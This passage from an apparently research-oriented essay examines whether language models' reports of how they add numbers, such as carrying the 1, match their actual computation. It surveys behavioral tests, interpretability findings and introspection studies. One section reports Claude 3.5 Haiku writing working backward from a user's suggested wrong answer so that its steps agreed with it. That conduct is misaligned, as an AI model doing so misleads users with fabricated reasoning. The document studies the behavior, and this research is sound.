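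Larger models can have trouble with other bases too. Raju and Netrapalli found that all three of their models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, although each binary column is easy to add. Unfamiliarity may be the reason, but binary sums also have much longer carry chains. A binary column passes on any carry it receives if its digits sum to 1, which happens half the time with random digits. A decimal column does so if its digits sum to 9, which happens a tenth of the time.

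Sometimes a model fails on a changed problem because it misreads the numbers. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 recognized a disguised addition, 34825+6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. Since 9496 is 3425+6071, o3 may have dropped the 8 from the first number and then added correctly, although the paper presents the error as a failure of basic addition.

A correct answer in another base is ambiguous too. A reasoning model can convert 36 and 59 from base 11 to base 10, giving 39 and 64, add them to get 103, and convert that back to 94. It gets the right answer without carrying at 11, and it may add 39 and 64 by any method. Where the provider shows the reasoning, a researcher can check for these conversions. Otherwise the test is more informative in the answer-only condition, where a model can't write them out.

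### Suggesting an answer

A researcher can also keep the problem the same and change the text around it. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the answer that a user suggested, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its written steps on a cosine problem to match the suggestion, while its steps on a square root problem stayed correct.

In one version of the cosine problem, which included a multiplication by 5, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine of 23,423 was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The researchers' tracing showed that the model had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so with only this one suggestion, 0.8 might have looked like a slightly inaccurate calculation. Changing the suggestion showed that the model's value depended on it.

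The same test works for sums. A researcher could tell a model that a user thinks 36+59 is 85, and in other conversations suggest 95 or 105. If the written carry changes from 0 to 1 to 2 to match the suggestions, the working is not an independent calculation. If the model keeps writing a carry of 1 and answering 95, the suggestion didn't determine its answer, but the model may have memorized the answer and written standard working around it. A correct answer under every suggestion would not by itself show that a model had used its written steps for the square root of 64 either, because that answer is just as familiar. Lindsey and colleagues also had the tracing as evidence.

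Claude's written steps followed the suggestion on a problem it couldn't calculate directly, but it is unlikely to follow suggestions about easy sums, whatever method it uses to add. Long sums that the model sometimes gets wrong are therefore probably the most informative.

### Inserting a false carry

Some interfaces let a researcher write the beginning of a model's answer for the model to continue. For 36+59, the researcher could write "6+9=15, write 5, carry 2" and see whether the model finishes with 105. If the researcher inserts carries of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in separate conversations, a model that uses the carry should answer 85, 95, 105 and 115, respectively. Without such an interface, the researcher has to present the working as someone else's, and the model may then defer to that person or look for mistakes.

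Such a test can easily mislead, as Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia tested ten open models with 3 to 33 billion parameters on school word problems with altered solutions. In one experiment, every step of the solution was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%.

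In another experiment, Garcia altered the arithmetic in the last third of each solution, for example by swapping plus and minus signs or raising numbers by 1. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. The altered part included the line that stated the answer, and the model had mostly been copying that line. When Garcia removed it from the same 300 solutions and altered the remaining steps, accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. A test with a false carry should therefore stop before any text that gives the final sum.

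Garcia also recommends having the model answer each question without writing any steps, since a model that does just as well that way may answer correctly despite an inserted error. Almost any current model can answer 36+59 without writing steps, so the test needs longer sums that the model often gets wrong without them and right with them. Garcia built 60 such problems, in which early steps set values that later steps needed and no line stated the answer. Altering the early steps lowered accuracy by 77 points, so a model can depend heavily on its written steps when it can't easily answer without them.

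The text around a false carry can also reveal the correct one. When Dalton blocked a model's attention to a line that used a carry, the model could probably recover the carry from the line before. Similarly, a model that reads "6+9=15, carry 2" can ignore the 2 and take the correct carry from the 15. A researcher could remove that clue by adding a condition with "6+9=25, write 5, carry 2". A model that carries 1 in the first version but 2 in the second is probably still reading its working, but taking the carry from the sum.

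### When the answer follows the error, and when it doesn't

If the answer changes with the inserted carry, the written carry affects the result. This supports the model's report that it carries when it works out sums in writing, although a very compliant model might follow almost any text. A longer sum allows a stricter check, because a false carry into the hundreds column should raise the hundreds digit by 1 and leave the tens and ones unchanged. (If the hundreds digit is already 9, the thousands should change too.) If the false carry changes digits throughout the answer, the strange text may just have confused the model.

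If a model follows the error, that is only weak evidence of how it adds in the answer-only condition. It may use a carry that it finds in the text but add by another method when it has to answer at once. It may also treat a carry that a researcher inserted differently from one it worked out itself. Researchers can test how a model uses complete working by exchanging reasoning between models, as Dalton did with versions of Olmo from different stages of training.

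When a model ignores a false carry, its written working may have had no effect on the answer, but the model may also have recalculated the column from the original digits or noticed the mistake. If it writes that the carry should be 1 and goes on correctly, it is clearly checking the working. If it gives 95 without comment, the best guide is its accuracy on such sums without written working. If that accuracy is high, the model probably didn't need the carry, but if it is low, the model must have used something in the text, most likely the digits or the other lines.

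More capable models will probably ignore inserted errors more often, which makes the result harder to interpret. Qwen 2.5-32B almost never accepted the wrong final line in Garcia's word problems. It may have relied on the correct steps above that line, or it may have solved the problem itself and made little use of the steps or the final line. Both would produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the written steps.

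## Comparison with mechanisms found inside models

A model's answer alone can't show why it ignored a false carry, but someone with access to the network can investigate further. Several teams have worked out, at least in part, how particular networks add. Their findings can be used to check whether a researcher who saw only the sums and the output would have reached the same conclusion.

### Networks that only add

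The most complete accounts of how a model does arithmetic come from tiny networks trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* describes a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer from the left, one digit at a time. Training covered only 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the network can't have memorized the rest. To get a middle digit of the answer, it adds the two digits in that column and checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to 9, and whether the column after that produces a carry.

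Checking the two columns to the right is enough to determine whether a digit receives a carry, unless both columns sum to 9. In 1445+2555=4000, a carry from the ones column passes through the tens and the hundreds. To choose the thousands digit, the network adds 1 and 2, then checks the hundreds and tens columns for a carry. The hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens digits don't produce a carry by themselves, so the network would write 3 and answer 3000. The researchers' analysis predicted errors on such chains, and their experiments confirmed that the network handled sums like 45+55 well but was unreliable on sums like 445+555.

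Researchers could also have found this by testing the network from the outside. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that the one-layer network is about 99% accurate, so 10,000 random sums would yield about 100 errors. With random digits, both columns in a given adjacent pair sum to 9 only 1% of the time. If most of the errors began just to the left of such a pair, a researcher could confidently infer a two-column lookahead.

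But as with one-column lookahead, a faulty right-to-left adder would give the same answers if it let a carry pass through only one column that sums to 9. Internal evidence can distinguish the two methods. The researchers replaced the network's activity at each step with an average value. Replacing it at steps before the equals sign didn't affect the answer, and replacing it at each later step affected mainly one digit. The network calculated each digit one step before writing it, so it calculated the ones digit last.

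Quirke and colleagues also trained two-layer networks that make at most one error in a million sums. These networks sort the columns into those that always send a carry (10 or more), those that might (exactly 9) and those that can't (8 or less). They then resolve the uncertain columns, each of which sends a carry only if the column to its right does. In 44444+55556=100000, four columns are uncertain, and the network has to resolve all four before it can write the first 1.

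Behavior reveals very little about how these networks add. A perfect column adder would give the same answers, and the networks make almost no errors to classify. Token probabilities don't help either. One network's final training loss implies that it typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 0.99999998, so the other digits' probabilities are too small to be informative. A report that this network worked out the carries would be fairly accurate, but a report that it added the ones and then the tens would not, because the network still determines the digits of its answer from left to right. No test of the answers could show which report is accurate.

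### Many small rules

General language models have far more parts, and researchers disagree about how to describe what they do. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorized table. In their account, many neurons (individual units of the network) each follow a simple rule about the numbers.

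Their running example is 226−68=158. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. These two neurons are hypothetical, but the team found neurons of both types. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third, so this process reaches the answer without borrowing a 1.

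The team found that about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. They assigned 91% of these neurons to a type of rule. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because each one depends on several types of rule.

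If a model adds this way, carries have no special role. Its wrong answers should obey some of the rules and break others. For example, 168 would be a wrong answer to 226−68 with the right last digit and in the right range. Accuracy should also vary between sums that look equally hard to someone adding in columns. Nikankin and colleagues did not test these predictions. Their analysis of failures compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The failed problems had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less.

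Without looking inside the model, a researcher could probably have established only that carries don't explain the errors. Hundreds of small rules can produce almost any pattern of mistakes, so no particular pattern would be strong evidence for them. The small-rules theory is also broad enough to include other theories as special cases. For example, the rough and exact paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced for 36+59 resemble a rule about range and a rule about last digits.

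### Adding by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found a more orderly mechanism. In their account, each number has a position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a position along a line. The circles and line together form the helix mentioned earlier. The models add two numbers by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm.

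For 36+59, the circle of 10 gives the last digit: 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending halfway around, at 5. On the circle of 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, which points to 95. A small error on the large circle could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but the smaller circles would rule those answers out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because size alone is too imprecise. They found that a straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly. But adding along that line got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

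Errors of 10 are likely under this account. If the circles of 2, 5 and 10 are right and the large circle is slightly off, the nearest wrong answers that fit are 10 too high or 10 too low. GPT-J gave wrong answers to 19.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

An answer that is 10 too low could also come from a lost carry, and Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for this. If GPT-J were losing carries, these answers should come mainly from sums where the ones digits total 10 or more. They found no significant difference between these errors and the other cases, so they rejected this explanation.

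That test uses only the questions and the answers, so anyone could have run it without examining the model's internals. It is also convincing, although a non-significant result can simply mean too little data. GPT-J gave a number in more than half of its roughly 1,950 wrong answers, so at least 445 of them were 10 too low. In random sums, the ones digits produce a carry 45% of the time. If even a fifth of the 445 errors came from dropping a carry, and the rest were unrelated to carrying, about 56% of the 445 sums would have a carry. With that many errors, the test would probably have detected the difference.

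The behavioral and internal evidence therefore both indicate that GPT-J doesn't add two-digit numbers by carrying and sometimes dropping a carry. The behavioral evidence could not have revealed the helix, since two-path addition and a bag of heuristics also predict errors of 10 in both directions. An excess of low answers is also poor evidence for lost carries, since Kantamneni and Tegmark trace GPT-J's excess to output scores that are generally higher for smaller numbers.

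The two studies describe GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B differently. Nikankin and colleagues regard repeating patterns of this kind as one part of a larger mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see a coherent algorithm. Part of the difference may be due to scale, because a neuron that reads the circle of 10 would look, on its own, like a rule about last digits. The test conditions also differed. GPT-J got 23% of additions right with numbers up to 300 and a bare prompt, and 80.5% with numbers below 100 and an instruction to output only a number. The disagreement matters less for checking a report such as "I carried the 1", because neither account includes a carry.

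### A search for the carry itself

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked directly for a carry inside models as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods of analyzing networks. If part of a model stores whether the ones column produced a carry, that part should hold a 1 during 17+25 and a 0 during 30+47. Copying its activity from the second sum into the first should then make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

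The team used several methods to find such a part in two models, testing only sums the models normally got right. Among the four methods that selected particular features, the best result matched the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-2-2B. On multiple-choice science questions, the same methods matched the predictions up to 100% of the time when they targeted the model's chosen answer. So the methods can work well when a model stores something in the form they are meant to detect.

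The low scores are evidence against a single, separable carry at the places the team searched. They don't rule out a carry spread over several tokens or layers, because each test changed the activity at only one token and one layer. They also don't rule out a carry in longer numbers.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for combining behavioral tests with tests of internal mechanisms. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it got 98% of their 10,000 sums right, which leaves about 200 errors. Sorting these by whether the ones digits produce a carry, as they did for GPT-J, would show whether the errors support the same conclusion as the search for a carry variable.

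### Information that a model contains but may not use

Dalton looked for carries in three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training. Its developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally to produce answers that a program could check. The main test had 128 sums for each length of two, four and six digits, including sums with no carry, with one carry and with a carry through every column.

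Dalton trained probes to predict the carry into each column from the model's internal activity. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probes were right 71% of the time in the earliest version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, they did little or no better than that guess. They could not recover the digits of the answer at either point.

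Even 74% is weak evidence that the model had worked out a carry. With random digits, someone who sees only one of the two digits in a column can predict correctly 75% of the time whether the pair produces a carry, by guessing yes when the digit is 6 or more. This works because larger digits produce a carry with more of the ten possible partners, from one partner for a 1 to nine for a 9. Dalton's sums were not purely random, so the 75% is only a rough guide. But a probe could score about this well by reading one of the original digits, without detecting any calculation.

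To find out whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to change it in three ways. The test cases were sums where flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer:

- Shifting the model's activity along the direction that the probe had learned did no more to favor the predicted answer than shifting it along random directions.
- A method that learns which part of the activity to swap between two sums produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases in the earliest version and 8 of 64 in the final one, even though it swapped about half of the activity at the chosen location.
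- Copying the activity from the eight tokens just before the column's calculation never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 cases.

The probes alone might have suggested that Olmo carries, but the interventions neither support nor refute that conclusion. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread across tokens or layers, or stored in a form these methods can't isolate. The last two interventions also took place in the middle of written reasoning. If an earlier line still contained "carry 1", the model could have read the carry from there, as it seemed to do when Dalton blocked its attention to a single line.

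### What Olmo's answers suggest

Some of Dalton's most useful evidence can be gathered without access to the models' internals. In one condition, the models had to write the digits of the answer from right to left, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.9% in the final version and from 81.6% to 22.7% in the earliest. This order should be convenient for a model that adds the ones first, because it could write each digit as soon as that digit was computed. The two conditions used different sums, and reversed answers are unfamiliar, so the drop doesn't prove that the model starts from the left, but it doesn't support the claim that the ones come first either.

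Accuracy by type of carry is harder to interpret. The three versions correctly answered 97% to 100% of the sums with the longest carry chains, but only 66% to 74% of the decoys, whose digits look as if they would produce a long chain but don't. Taken alone, this result seems to count against both one-column lookahead, which should fail on long chains, and the column method, which should make more errors when there are more carries.

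Another possible reason the long chains were easy is that sums like 9999+1, which have a carry in every column, are also familiar and have very simple answers. Dalton searched the public data from the later stages of training for the test sums and found 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums, but only one of the 98 four-digit sums, 9999+1=10000. Chains made from varied digits, such as 3478+2526, would be a fairer test. The scores also combine answers with and without written working, so they can't be attributed to a single way of adding.

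Dalton also exchanged written reasoning between versions. In one experiment with 100 sums, mostly of two digits, a model read the working that it or another version had written, up to the final answer, and then completed it:

| Version that answers | No working | Working from the earliest version | Working from the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 98% | 91% | 95% |

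The outcome depended on which version had written the working, not on which version read it. A separate exchange of working among all three versions, on 77 longer sums, gave the same result. The final version seems to have become better at writing useful steps, but there is no clear sign that it became better at using them.

The models did best on these mostly short sums when they had no written working. In ten cases, the earliest version's working led to a wrong answer, although both versions could answer correctly without any. After reading that working, the earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final version did so seven times. The text clearly affected the answer, even on sums where the model didn't need it. But the models may have copied the digits from the finished lines instead of following the carries, so the exchange is better evidence for the self-report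 "I used my written working" than for "I carried the 1".

### Before the working or during it

Researchers disagree about whether a model works out its answer before it starts writing or while it writes. If the answer comes first, the written columns may play no part in producing it, and a report based on them would describe the text rather than the calculation. Using probes, Goodfire found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, which supports the first view, at least for easier problems.

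Dalton tested this by interrupting Olmo's reasoning at natural breaks, such as the end of a line, and asking for the answer immediately. The test used 77 sums of four and six digits. The models could often give the right answer before any working, but their accuracy dropped sharply after the first few lines, stayed low or unstable for much of the working, and rose again near the end.

In the experiment with 100 sums, the models were right 98% or 99% of the time with no working, but only 17% to 22% of the time after reading two thirds of the working. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to add. A model interrupted after "6+9=15" may give 15 because that is the latest result on the page. Dalton similarly argues that unfinished working can bias the model toward intermediate numbers even if the final answer is still available inside the network.

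Dalton therefore also measured when an answer became stable, meaning that it was right at one break and every later one. In every combination of writer and reader, at most 19% of cases were stable halfway through the working, and at most 44% were stable four fifths of the way through.

These results are compatible with Goodfire's. A probe detects whether information about the answer is present, while an interruption shows what the model would write at that moment. The information can be present before the model would give that answer. Neither measurement shows whether the model recalculated the sum during its working or returned to an answer it already had.

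An outside researcher can run the interruption test through any interface that lets them supply the beginning of a response. An ordinary answer-only test would also show the high accuracy before the model writes any working. The probes require access to the model's internals, but in this case they don't resolve the question.

### Gaps in the answer key

Internal studies are also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which parts of GPT-J build the position of the sum on the helix, but not how those parts combine the two angles. When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The helix also explained less of Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods.

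The categories come partly from the researchers. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types of rule from patterns that people can recognize, and they warn that the model's own categories may differ. They studied models that read a whole number as one token, and they expect that models reading single digits might work differently. The first two algorithms that Quirke and colleagues proposed failed their tests, even though the network they studied was tiny and trained only to add.

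Researchers can rarely check methods for finding mechanisms inside models against a known answer, but Mueller and colleagues did so by training a network to contain a known mechanism for completing sentences with the right name. They scored each method by how often it ranked a connection in the mechanism above one outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect directly scored 0.28, even though it sounds like the most reliable approach. That score comes from fewer examples, because the method is slow.

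Tests of a model's answers can reveal mistakes or omissions in an account of its internal mechanism. For example, Gemma-2-9B's answers showed that it uses the ones column, which the lookahead circuit found by Baeumel and colleagues does not include.

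## Whether an accurate report shows self-knowledge

Suppose a model reports that it adds in columns and carries, and its errors, token probabilities and response to a false carry all fit that description. The report is probably accurate, but it could still have the same origin as the false report about 36+59. A model trained on textbooks can repeat their description of the column method whatever method it uses itself, so its report may match its computation only by luck.

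To rule out luck, we have to ask what the model would have said if it had added differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* makes this a separate requirement for introspection, called grounding, which an accurate report can still fail to meet. As *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explains, a report must depend causally on the internal property it describes, so that changing the property would change the report.

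Behavioral tests can check whether a model's report is accurate, but they have trouble showing whether it is grounded in the computation it describes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already written and may never use whatever produced it. An explanation that draws on the original computation can look identical in the transcript to a plausible reconstruction.

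### Reports that repeat published research

Even an unusual report can come from training data. A model that describes two-path addition probably didn't get the idea from a school textbook, but it could have gotten it from Anthropic's plain-language account of Claude's internal computation, published on March 27, 2025. Retellings such as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also mention the work on mental math. A model trained on text from after that date may be describing what researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

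No published study appears to have tested whether newer models are just repeating published accounts of how models add. One check is to ask the model how other language models add. If it gives the same two-path account for all of them, including models whose errors don't fit that account, it is probably repeating something it read. A researcher could also choose a model whose training text ends before March 2025, when the two-path account was published, or ask about a pattern of errors that nobody has published yet.

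### What a second model can say

Researchers who study introspection address both problems by asking a second model to describe the first. If the second model has the same evidence and does just as well, the first model's account doesn't show privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer lacks.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which researchers asked a model to report its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature equally well. Likewise, when a model reads "carry 1" in its own working and then reports carrying, another model could make the same report from the same text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in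 Large Language Models?* (2025) defends a weaker standard, under which reasoning about one's own text can count as introspection if it causally connects the internal state to the report. But that standard doesn't help in the answer-only condition, where the model has no working to read.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to define introspection. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. This excludes textbook knowledge and published findings, since the second model would have them too.

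Binder and colleagues trained one model on questions about its own behavior, trained a second on the same number of questions about the first, and tested both on new tasks. The second model was given examples of the first one's behavior instead of its full training data. The questions concerned hypothetical outputs, such as the second character of a reply, and the models had to answer without written reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

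The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where its behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained on questions about the new behavior.

This is good evidence for a limited kind of privileged access. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use self-simulation, in which the network works out the answer it would give and then extracts the property it was asked about. A model could use self-simulation to report that its answer to 36+59 would end in 5 without having any information about how it got the 5. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model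 to represent something about its own processing, such as the fact that it had guessed.

The advantage also disappeared when the question was about what influences an answer, which is closer to asking how a model adds. Llama predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway it with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Self-knowledge or similarity

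A model might predict itself best only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models without special training, including versions of one model that differed only in their random starting values.

One study compared the probabilities a model assigned to two slightly different sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The answers did not show this pattern on the 294 pairs where models disagreed enough to be informative. The correlations between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. They were higher for more similar models, but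 being the same model added nothing further. Four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions gave the same result.

This is evidence against privileged access in untrained models, at least for judgments about language. It offers another explanation for Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it, since their models also did poorly before training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better because they have access to their own learned concepts, but denies that this shows explicit awareness of how they process information.

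Similarity is a particular problem for addition because a second model that adds the same way as the first could describe the first accurately just by describing itself. The ideal second model would be nearly identical to the first but add differently.

Later results are mixed too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behavior than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), when models predicted their own behavior from a record of their past behavior, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when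 it predicted those models' behavior from the same records.

### Reporting the rule behind a choice

Predicting an output is different from describing how one produces it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking about method. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chose between two options of one kind, such as two condos. The options differed in five attributes, and each character gave every attribute a random weight *w* between −100 and 100. The character chose the option with the higher score:

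score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

where each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, which had not seen the choices, answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. So common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the accuracy. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, where the models relied on their existing preferences, the same training raised the correlations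 from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

These reports accurately describe the rule behind a decision, so the study is more relevant to arithmetic than Binder's. But it doesn't test privileged access, because the comparison models had not seen the same evidence. An outsider who read all 5,000 training choices might have reported the weights just as well, since the researchers could estimate weights from choices. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to use the weights may also have taught the models to state them.

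### Training models to explain their computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe three things:

- What kind of text activates a given internal feature, such as the names of cities.
- What happens to the output when researchers copy internal activity from one sentence into another, for example from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of".
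- Whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the answer, and to what.

To test explanations of copied activity and hints, the researchers ran each experiment and counted an explanation as correct only if it matched the outcome exactly. Qwen3-8B got 64.0% right when explaining the effects of copied activity on itself, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen. For hints, the scores were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on copied activity and 8.9% on hints when explaining itself.

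For features, a language model rated how well each description matched a reference description. In a second test, the explainers described whole snapshots of internal activity. A simulator used each description to predict how strongly the pattern would appear across a text, and the score was the correlation with its actual strength. The model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B:

| Explainer | Match to reference (out of 100) | Snapshots (correlation × 100) |
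|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, best version | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The model explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained it, but its close relatives explained it about as well. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the models' internal activity is. The feature results are therefore better evidence that similarity to the model helps than that the model has an advantage no other model shares. Self-simulation could account for much of the advantage on hints, because Qwen can answer the question to get the response it would give without the hint.

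Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a wider range of behavior and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. They used an automated system to find odd responses to realistic prompts, such as a wrong description of a piece of code, and to test which prompt edits would change them. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of such edits on their own responses and each other's, using about 24,000 examples per predicted model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

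### Could such training reach arithmetic?

Li's method needs correct explanations to train on, and experiments inside a network could supply some for addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes changing the part of a network that handles the ones digit so that the new digit should come with a carry. The researchers checked whether only the ones digit of the answer changed, giving 572 for example, or the carry was added too, giving 582. A model trained on thousands of such outcomes might learn to predict how changing its ones digit would affect its answer. But the training would be limited to what researchers already know. For example, the search for a separate carry inside Llama-3.1-8B was inconclusive, so they can't reliably label that model's reports of carrying as true.

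A developer without access to a model's internals could reward the model whenever its description of its method fits its behavioral signatures. A model whose errors fall where one-column lookahead predicts would then be rewarded for saying "I check only the next column." The faulty right-to-left adder makes the same errors, so it would be rewarded for the same sentence, even though the sentence would be false. Either model could also earn the reward by learning which sums it gets wrong and which description goes with them, without any information about its own method.

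Karvonen's results suggest that predicting the test's result is the easier thing to learn. Training on the outcomes of edits carried over to new kinds of prompts, but training on written explanations gave mixed results. The large model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model didn't improve. On other behavior, the explanations given after training misled strong readers with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

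*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism that accurate reports can reflect self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty for departing from that behavior. The behavior still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behavior in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. This effect disappeared when the penalty was removed.

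A model can't produce this result by simply imitating the training explanations, so training can link a model's reports to its current behavior. But these explanations were predictions of how the model would respond without a certain cue. A model could learn to predict its addition mistakes equally well and still misdescribe how it adds.

### A test for addition

Mistral-7B would be a good subject for a second-model test because it makes mistakes that you would not expect from textbook addition. In the lookahead experiments, it often failed on sums like 256+142, which need no carry, but never on sums like 236+125, which do. It also came out in 2023, before the study that found this pattern.

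In fresh conversations, the researcher asks Mistral which of two sums it would be more likely to get wrong if it had to answer at once, or whether there would be no difference. Each of the 200 pairs contains one sum without a carry, like 256+142, and one with a carry, like 236+125, in random order. A model that relies on textbook knowledge should choose the sum with the carry. With specific sums, the model could also use self-simulation and compare how certain it is of each answer, so a second version describes the two types of sum in words.

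The second model is Llama-3-8B, which is similar in size to Mistral but got almost all sums of both types right. Gemma-2-2B would be a poor choice because it has the same weakness as Mistral. The researcher trains Mistral and Llama on the same few thousand questions about Mistral's answers, leaving out every sum with a column that adds up to 9. Both models then answer the test questions about Mistral. The researcher also repeats the procedure with Llama as the subject, where the right answer is that there is no difference between the two types of sums.

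Llama differs from Mistral in many ways, so the researcher also has a copy of the trained Mistral practice sums like 256+142 until it stops making these mistakes. The copy gets no further training on questions about itself. It is nearly identical to the original, so if its reports change to match its new behavior, its similarity to the original can't explain the change.

The result would support self-knowledge if Mistral chose sums like 256+142 much more often than Llama did when both were asked about Mistral, and if the changed copy stopped choosing them. With 200 pairs, a difference between 70% and 50% would be about four times its standard error. The result would count against self-knowledge if Llama did just as well, or if the copy kept reporting a weakness it no longer had. If both models chose the sums with carries, they would probably be relying on textbook knowledge.

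Success would show that Mistral has information about where it makes mistakes. To test whether it also has information about its method, the researcher would ask it whether it works out carries from the right, looks mainly at the next column, or estimates the total. If Mistral predicts its mistakes correctly but reports that it works out carries from the right, its self-knowledge probably doesn't extend to its method. A report that it looks mainly at the next column would fit its errors better, but the faulty right-to-left adder would fit them too. To distinguish those two, the researcher would have to change how information about carries moves through the network and check whether the report changes with it.
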